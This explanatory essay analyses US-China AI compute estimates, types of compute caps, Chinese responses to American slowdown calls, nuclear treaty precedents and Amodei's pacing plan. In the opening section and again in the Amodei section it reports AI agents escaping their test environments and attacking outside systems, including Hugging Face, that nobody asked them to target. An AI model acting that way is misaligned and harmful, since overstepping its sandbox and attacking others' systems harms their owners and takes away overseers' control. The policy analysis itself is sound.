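# Why a compute cap set during a US lead looks like permanent inferiority to China

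## What a compute cap limits, and how far ahead the United States is

A compute cap is an agreed limit on compute, the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Several plans for slowing the development of advanced AI would have the United States and China accept a cap together, so that neither could pull ahead while the other held back. But the United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, and a cap that held each country at its present level would preserve that gap. The Chinese government could therefore see the agreement as a commitment to stay behind permanently.

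A compute cap became more politically realistic in the autumn of 2026. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then called for "pacing", which means deliberately developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, more slowly than possible without stopping. Limiting compute is one way to do this.

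### What compute is and what it does

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A chip's work is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. A national compute stock is the total, in H100-equivalents, of all the AI chips in a country. The compute ratio is the American stock divided by the Chinese one.

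Developers need chips to train a model, which means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 in 2023, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Using a trained model also takes chips, because every question it answers and every task an AI agent does requires more computation. Serving ten times as many users, or running ten times as many agents, takes about ten times the chips. Developers also use chips for experiments to decide which ideas to try in a full training run.

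RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products at once, supply a large market, or try out many new designs. Likewise, a country with less compute can train one model that matches the best abroad, but it can support fewer leading companies and run fewer copies of their models. RAND adds that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

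A compute stock determines how fast a developer can compute, while the size of a training run is the total computation it uses, measured in FLOP. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed they achieve and the time they run. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s working for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, though real runs fall short of the rated speed. A developer with a ninth as many chips can reach the same total by running them nine times as long. Limits on stocks and limits on training runs therefore have different effects, and a country short of chips may find one much easier to accept than the other.

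### Why chips are easier to count than software

A trained model is a file, so it can be copied and taken across a border undetected. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead in models overnight by stealing weights or copying research secrets. Better training methods spread as easily, through papers or employees who change jobs.

Chips are heavy, expensive goods from very few suppliers. Almost all AI computing power runs on chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwanese plants also package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can follow shipments through customs records, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips from sellers' reported revenue, buyers' capital spending and the work of industry analysts, according to its *Methodology*.

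Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profiles a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It estimates the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips known to be available. Epoch AI made this estimate without inspectors or cooperation from the Chinese government. An agreement that provided for inspections could presumably produce a more accurate one.

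Smuggling limits what such methods can achieve. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The customs records pointed to the smuggling only after it had happened, and they didn't show where the chips went.

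### How large the American lead is

Two direct estimates of the ratio from 2026 nearly agree. Parrack, writing in October for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026) gives a round figure of 10 to 1, with a likely range of 9 to 1 to 12 to 1. It defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each, but leaves open whether a chip counts toward the country where it is located or the country of its owner. That choice can change the ratio by a factor of about two.

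Counting by location gives the smaller lead. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Dan Wang uses the same multiple in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay of November 2026. Weighting by performance greatly lowers China's share. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are much weaker on average.

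The gap is wider when measured by ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, a lead of 13 or 14 to 1 without counting other American owners. These figures exclude chips smuggled into China. They also exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, according to its *FAQ*.

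An estimate of the compute Chinese developers can actually use has to include both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. If American companies could use all the rest, which overstates their position, the American lead would be about 6 to 1. It would be about 10 to 1 at the low end of the range for China and 3 to 1 at the high end.

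These figures conflict less than they seem to. ChinaTalk breaks its total down as follows:

- chips bought legally from foreign companies: about 460,000 H100-equivalents
- chips made in China: about 904,000, of which Huawei supplied some 700,000
- chips smuggled into the country: about 452,000
- compute that Chinese companies reach remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia: about 1,026,000

Legal purchases and Huawei's chips together make up nearly 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure for China's share by owner. Adding chips from other Chinese makers and smuggled chips brings China to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure by location. Counting remote access raises China's share to 14%. So most of the disagreement is about which chips to count as China's. These matches are limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Huawei and many of the legal purchases from Epoch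 AI.

Some of the largest items are also the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, higher than ChinaTalk's, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That covers only chips physically moved into China. ChinaTalk's range for remote access is 600,000 to 1.8 million. Even Huawei's output is in dispute. AI Frontiers cites a Trump administration estimate of 200,000 chips for 2025 and one of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In a companion ChinaTalk article with the same main title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry must need for the work it does. He too reached about 2.8 million, but cautioned that both counts might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

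Measuring compute in H100-equivalents adds some error because the unit counts a chip's rated arithmetic speed and ignores memory and software. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. The unit therefore understates China's capacity for that work. It may overstate China's capacity where Huawei's chips fall short of their rated speed.

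Nine to one is a reasonable middle figure for the United States' compute advantage over China as a country. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to 1, because several American labs and many other customers share the national stock.

The lead is also still growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and 何 reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. A cap that took effect a year later would probably start from a larger gap.

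Anyone drafting a cap would first have to decide which country each chip counts toward. Suppose a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia from an American cloud company. Its chips could be counted as Malaysian by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use. A limit on chips located in the United States and China would not cover them, and Chinese companies could keep renting more.

### How export controls helped to produce the gap

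The gap comes partly from investment and partly from government policy. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, a boom with no Chinese equivalent, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. US and allied export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These rules have cut Chinese companies off from the best foreign chips and slowed their efforts to make their own.

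According to AI Frontiers, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies before 2022. That year Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the new aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and certain other fields. New rules in October 2022 barred sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic power. Chinese companies bought them for a year, until Washington restricted them too. Sales of the much weaker H20 remained legal until April 2025.

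Chips also got past the controls in other ways. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC neglected basic checks on its customer and breached the restrictions by making about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for computing power equal to roughly a million H100s. The United States then loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many as American customers do.

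Projections of the compute each country would add in 2026 show how much the ratio depends on such decisions. IFP, a Washington think tank, expected the United States to add 31 times as much as China if all American chip exports to China were banned and there was no smuggling. Astral Codex Ten, citing the think tank's work, puts the multiple at 10 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and at about 2 if Washington approved sales of a near-frontier Nvidia chip. These are yearly additions, which change the total stock only gradually. Some American politicians already treat the ratio as a target. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's.

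### What a cap can limit

The word "cap" covers several rules. A freeze holds each country's compute stock at its level on the day of the agreement. A growth limit lets both stocks rise by the same percentage. A per-run cap limits the FLOP used to train any one AI model, but not the number of chips. An equal national cap sets the same ceiling on total compute for each country, regardless of how much it holds now. The table applies each rule to the same starting point.

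**Illustration: the United States starts with 9 units of compute and China with 1**

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| Growth limit, after both stocks double | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 | 16 |
| Per-run cap | 9 at the start, free to grow | 1 at the start, free to grow | 9 to 1 at the start | 8 at the start |
| Equal national cap at 9 | 9 | up to 9 | down to 1 to 1 | down to 0 |

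Under a freeze, the simplest case, both countries may replace worn-out chips but neither may add to its total performance, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for as long as the agreement lasts.

A growth limit can widen the absolute gap between the two countries, even though it sounds more generous to the one behind because its stock keeps rising. If both stocks grow at a yearly rate *g* for *n* years, the United States has 9(1 + *g*)ⁿ units and China has (1 + *g*)ⁿ. The ratio stays at 9 to 1, while the difference, 8(1 + *g*)ⁿ, grows every year. After three doublings, China would have 8 units, nearly as many as the United States had at the start, and the United States would have 72.

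Under a per-run cap, the two countries' models can be equal. Suppose the largest permitted run takes half a unit of compute for three months. China can carry out two such runs at a time and the United States eighteen. If each country trains a single model, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. When both put the same amount *x* into training, the United States has (9 − *x*)/(1 − *x*) times as much left as China, and this ratio rises as *x* rises. Parrack similarly finds that if China put half its compute into research and development and American labs only matched that amount, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much left for running AI.

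Whether a per-run cap equalises anything also depends on its level, which draft treaties express as a number of FLOP. If the largest permitted run took two units for three months, China would need all its chips for six months to complete one, while the United States could finish in three months with less than a quarter of its stock. A high enough cap would not restrain either country's next model and would leave the American training advantage unchanged. Parrack's own example of pacing is a limit on the compute that labs spend on research and development, which covers many small experiments as well as single large runs. Like a per-run cap, it does not restrict the running of finished models.

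An equal national cap at 9 would instead stop US growth on the first day, while China could still grow ninefold. At the world's 2025 growth rate, a ninefold increase would take two years, but China's share of the total has been falling, so its stock has grown more slowly than that. The cap would not supply the chips China needs to grow, so if export controls stayed in force, its growth would depend on how many chips Chinese factories could make.

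The effect of a cap also depends on its level. A cap of 5 units would require the United States to retire four of its nine. A cap of 20 would let both countries keep building. The United States would probably reach that cap long before China, since it would need to slightly more than double its stock, while China would need to multiply its own by twenty.

A treaty could state any of these rules in words that apply to both countries alike, but the same rule can still affect them unequally. The kind of inequality depends on what the agreement caps. It could keep the ratio of the two countries' chips fixed, let the difference between their stocks widen, leave them with equal models in unequal numbers, or halt growth only in the country that is ahead.

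## Why Beijing reads a freeze as containment

Chinese commentators use "containment" to mean American efforts to stop China from catching up in technology. A freeze fits that description better than the other caps because China would be promising to stay at about a ninth of American compute. This objection to a freeze is serious, and parts of the American case for slowing down have strengthened it. It is less certain that the Chinese government itself holds this view. The American calls of September 2026 were about the speed of frontier development and did not ask China to freeze its chips, so the Chinese replies are only indirect evidence of how Beijing would receive a freeze.

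### Replies to the September slowdown calls

Amodei published his essay on Saturday, 12 September, and Altman and Musk backed him the same weekend. On Monday Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for comment, mentioning Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage in AI would put American national security at risk. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, answered in three sentences, recorded in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He said AI mattered to the wellbeing of all humanity, asked all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development", and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. He named no company and did not mention chips, containment or American supremacy. He also did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

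Several outlets reported something harsher. SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), a digest of an American news report, says the ministry accused the executives themselves of "malicious competition", apparently another translation of the same remark. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". That attribution is doubtful, because Stan took the line from Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, and when Global Times returned to the subject two days later, the only ministry it quoted was the Foreign Ministry. By December, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) was describing the ministry's reply as a charge that the proposals aimed to preserve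 American technological supremacy, a stronger claim than Guo's own words.

His answer fits what Chinese officials say about AI elsewhere. In June his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). At the September press conference, Guo also described Xi Jinping's new proposals to the BRICS group of emerging economies, including an initiative for open-source AI, and said China would help developing countries benefit equally from new technology. A slowdown designed partly by companies that keep their best models closed would fit poorly with this policy of spreading AI widely, even if the same rules applied to everyone.

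State media made the charge of containment openly. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes three experts who see the same aim behind both sides of the American debate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. Amodei wanted a slowdown, but also tighter chip controls. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that companies struggling to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested heavily without gaining an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a commerce ministry research institute, said Americans think in zero-sum terms and expect any country that gets ahead to push them down, because they would do the same.

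Global Times had already gathered three other researchers on 14 September. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, made a more precise complaint. According to Stan's summary, Xiang said that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet proposes to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

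Xiang was right about the restrictions. The essay asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The suspicion that safety is only a pretext has weaker support. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down", but on 30 November, by Faisal's account, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman disclosed that OpenAI had slowed its work too. Six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic spent part of it securing its model weights, which also helps protect the American lead, but it is still more than Ma expected. Global Times chose all six experts, so their agreement is weak evidence about the range of opinion in China.

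Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, had made a different complaint before the September calls. It called American proposals to control AI "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. This objection is about who writes the rules, so it would apply even to equal limits if Anthropic or OpenAI had drafted them.

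### What Trump and Xi agreed

Less than two weeks after Guo's reply, Xi went to Washington for a three-day summit, where he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House announced that the dialogue would next meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement left unclear how serious an incident must be before one government contacts the other, and what each must disclose. China confirmed the channel and the November date in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

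Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump intends to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control".

Neither leader accepted any limit on compute. A channel for reporting accidents reduces neither country's capability, so the country that is behind can agree to it as easily as the one that is ahead. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That is useful, but neither government learned much from the agreement about whether the other would accept a cap.

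The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but does not say what the guardrails are. It adds that Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). So the American government was apparently making it harder for China to buy the chips it lacks in the same autumn that Americans were calling for a shared slowdown.

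### The containment argument, step by step

Chinese commentators tend to assert that a slowdown is containment without spelling out why. Their remarks, together with the work of outside analysts, supply the parts of an argument against a freeze:

1. American export controls helped to produce the compute gap.
2. A freeze would turn those controls, which Washington can lift, into a treaty duty that binds China.
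3. Both governments expect AI to help decide which country is stronger, economically and militarily.
4. By signing, China would therefore accept second place in a decisive technology, with no date at which that ends.

Export controls contributed to the gap, though nobody can say exactly how large it would be without them. To a Chinese official, where the idea for the controls came from may matter as much as how much of the gap they caused. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay by an analyst critical of the controls, traces them to "compute governance", the proposal to steer AI development by restricting hardware. AI safety researchers popularised the proposal, including Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They were concerned about misuse by anyone, but the essay argues that Washington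 narrowed that concern to China over 2021 and 2022. The first sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022.

Beijing has therefore already faced compute limits, in the form of export controls aimed at its own industry, and some of the people who now argue for a shared limit also argued for those controls. The essay quotes supporters of the controls who hoped to isolate adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Under that strategy, the isolation is meant to get China to sign. A Chinese commentator who opposes a freeze would probably need to cite little more than that quotation. This history does not settle what a new agreement would do, because export controls bind only China, while a freeze would also stop American companies from building.

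The strongest part of the argument is that a freeze would turn a US policy into a Chinese obligation. Under export controls, China can still make its own chips, buy what Washington permits and rent computing power abroad. Chinese factories made nearly a third of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese developers. A freeze would restrict that source too, because a new Huawei chip would count against the ceiling just like a smuggled Nvidia chip. Washington can also reverse its export controls, as it did with Nvidia's H200, but China could escape a treaty only by leaving or breaking it.

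A freeze would probably hold back Chinese chipmaking as well. If AI chips last five years, a country at its ceiling replaces a fifth of its stock each year. With the United States frozen at 9 units and China at 1, the United States would need 1.8 units of new chips a year and China 0.2. Chinese chipmakers could sell abroad if the agreement let them, but their home market would stay at a ninth of the American one, and chipmakers improve largely by producing in volume. In July 2026 Asia Times described a Chinese consensus that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. Anyone who believes that sees the present gap as temporary and expects a freeze to make it last. The belief may be too optimistic, since the American lead has been growing.

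Americans supply much of the evidence that AI will decide national strength. Qi notes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark in September that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. According to The Cairo Review's essay, American officials believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen whom Global Times also quoted, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

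Beijing's own view is harder to establish. Chinese officials worry that Anthropic's model Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon against China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. That is a narrower fear than losing a race for world power. According to the Cairo Review's essay, officials in Beijing know the American theory of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

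This makes it harder to persuade China to sign. The usual reason for slowing down is that AI may soon become extraordinarily powerful, and the more a Chinese official believes that, the worse second place looks. An official who doubts it has little reason to slow down. The case for signing is most persuasive to officials who fear that nobody will be able to control such systems, because a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it cannot control.

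China's objection holds even if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a 9 to 1 US lead in total compute is roughly 37 to 1 per person. A freeze would restrict how many Chinese hospitals, factories and households could use AI, however good the models were.

The claim that a freeze would hold China in second place with no end date is the easiest to answer, because governments could give the freeze a fixed term or require both sides to renegotiate it after a few years. But an expiry date would not narrow the gap. When the freeze ended, both countries would start building again with the United States still 9 to 1 ahead in compute, and the United States would probably have the larger supply of new chips.

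### Limits that Chinese experts say they could accept

Chinese scientists and scholars discussed the calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Faisal relays the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. His roles put him closer to the government than the Global Times commentators, though he was not announcing policy. He opposed restrictions that hold back AI over "one concern or another", but would accept them for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

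Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to a handful of chief executives setting the pace. He wanted evidence and market forces to set it, with safety rules like those in civil aviation, where companies must meet strict requirements but can keep innovating.

Both panellists agreed that the industry already has to deal with the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors, which is also a central worry of the American executives. The disagreement was about the remedy. Gao would restrict any system with certain abilities rather than limit its developer's chips, as a freeze would do however the chips were used.

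Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that even the leading companies might fail to foresee a model breaking the limits they had placed on it. This counts against Gao's approach because, if Xue is right, a rule against dangerous systems might take effect only after someone had built one. That is a reason to limit something inspectors can measure beforehand, most obviously compute. Xue did not draw this conclusion himself, at least in Faisal's account.

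Other Chinese conditions concern status and supply. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a commentary in Singapore's *Straits Times*, that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. Zhou, though critical of American motives, told Global Times that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies had to coordinate. China also has organisations that other countries could coordinate with. According to the Cairo Review's essayist, who attended a meeting in Paris in February 2025, China introduced a network there of groups that test models and work on reducing risks.

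Chips come up early in Chinese discussions of such talks. A Fudan University commentary on the May 2026 summit in Beijing opens with export controls and calls advanced chips a critical hardware foundation for AI. A proposal that asked China to limit its compute but left export controls out of the negotiation would therefore start badly. None of these experts named a ratio or quantity of compute that China could accept, so their terms concern the form of an agreement more than its level.

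### China's record on nuclear limits

China faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The terms were the same for every country, but the three powers had already carried out hundreds of tests and China none. The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly. It exploded its first bomb 14 months later, above ground, and has never signed the treaty.

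The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered China better terms. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a device before 1967, a group that included China. Other members give up nuclear weapons in return for, among other things, a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. China still called the treaty discriminatory and did not join until 1992. Being behind cannot fully explain that delay, because the treaty gave China privileged status from the start.

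In 1996, while diplomats in Geneva were finishing a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, China completed a final series of tests. It held the last one in July and signed the treaty in September. By then it had tested about 45 times and the United States more than 1,000. China had not caught up when it signed, but it had apparently learned what it needed for its next generation of warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

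China has refused to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal. From 2019 the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms talks with Russia, and Beijing answered that the two larger powers should cut their stockpiles first. In 2020 a Chinese arms control official said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to its level, which he did not expect to happen. China then had roughly 300 warheads, and it narrowed the gap by building more while refusing to talk. By 2025 it had about 600 by outside estimates, compared with more than 5,000 for the United States, including retired warheads. That ratio is close to the current ratio between the two countries' compute.

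These decisions support part of the containment argument. China rejected a test ban that would have stopped it before it had a bomb, signed a similar one once it no longer needed to test, and has never accepted a ceiling on its number of warheads. A compute freeze would be a similar ceiling. The test ban is closer to a per-run cap, since it forbids an activity without limiting how many weapons each country can build.

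But China has also chosen to live with an inferior nuclear arsenal for decades. In April 2026 Guo repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first and kept its forces at the minimum level it required, according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). The recent build-up shows that the level China calls "minimum" can rise. Even so, Chinese leaders have not regarded numerical equality as a condition of security, though they have resisted foreign-imposed limits that arrive before they think they have enough.

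There are only a few cases, and other factors affected each. In 1963 China was bitterly split from the Soviet Union, which had withdrawn its help with the bomb. In 1992 it was trying to end the diplomatic isolation that followed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The leaders and circumstances are different in 2026.

Nuclear weapons also differ from compute because a country can have enough of them with far fewer than its rival. A few hundred warheads that could survive an attack can deter an enemy with thousands. Nobody has identified a comparable level for AI chips. Each additional chip adds useful capacity and, unlike a warhead, earns money. The Chinese government settled for a small nuclear force, but it might have no similar reason to settle for a small stock of compute.

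China also had less to lose by refusing in the nuclear case. By 1963 it was building its bomb largely with its own materials and factories, and the treaty's sponsors had little power to stop it. Its AI companies still depend on foreign chips and equipment, so if China refused a cap, they would still face the current export controls. China took 33 years to go from denouncing one test ban to signing another, and built the arsenal it wanted in that time, whereas the people who want to slow AI down are thinking in months and years.

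## The case for a slowdown that keeps the American lead

Many Americans who want to slow AI down also want to restrict China's supply of chips. They argue that a country with a lead can give up some of it for safety without falling behind. Their proposals would slow AI development in the United States rather than freeze it, and would ask the Chinese government to sign an agreement only at a late stage, if at all.

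### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now, after years of seeing little point in it. AI models increasingly help to build their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also alarmed him, because they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he fears, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

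1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

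China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei argues that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the phrase from Amodei's essay, which it attacks.

If American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *p* of full speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by 1 − *p* months every month and runs out after *L*/(1 − *p*) months. With a 12-month lead and half speed, China catches up after 24 months, in which the American companies make 12 months' worth of progress. A milder slowdown can last longer, but the total delay when the lead runs out is still *L* months. A 12-month lead therefore allows at most 12 extra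 months for safety work, however the companies spread them out.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But *2028* (2026), a policy paper his company, Anthropic, published in May, puts the American lead at "at least several months". The present lead is therefore probably too short for the slowdown he wants. This explains the proposals in the essay for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow Chinese developers and so give American ones more time. According to Shultz, Amodei has the same reason for wanting better security at American companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's.

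Amodei expects little from negotiation with China. Shultz reports that in a television interview he conceded only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI for bioterrorism. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident hotline but again rejected a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The essay mainly proposes American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general.

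The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14. A 14-day wait would use up very little of a lead of several months. Three waits of 60 to 90 days in one year could cause six to nine months of delay if researchers made no other progress in the meantime, though in practice they would make some.

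Critics who worry more about losing control of AI think a lead of this size is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Nobody knows how much time safety research needs. If a year is enough, the United States might manage alone with a larger lead, but if it takes a decade, keeping the lead cannot replace a deal with China.

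### Anthropic's plan to "lock in" a lead

*2028* describes how to get the larger lead by comparing two scenarios for that year. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, stopped most distillation and promoted American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic believes Washington may be able to "lock in" the larger lead if it acts soon.

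The plan relies on chips because governments can control them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *2028* cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is good evidence that China will stay short of chips if the controls hold, but weaker evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months in models, which the paper does not derive from the chip figures. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a ninth of the compute. Anthropic attributes that to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, so the forecast depends on how much of China's progress came from those sources and on whether Washington can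 cut them off.

The safety argument is that close races make people careless. If Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Amodei made the same case in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, saying that his worry about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed". He was particularly worried about a race between equals.

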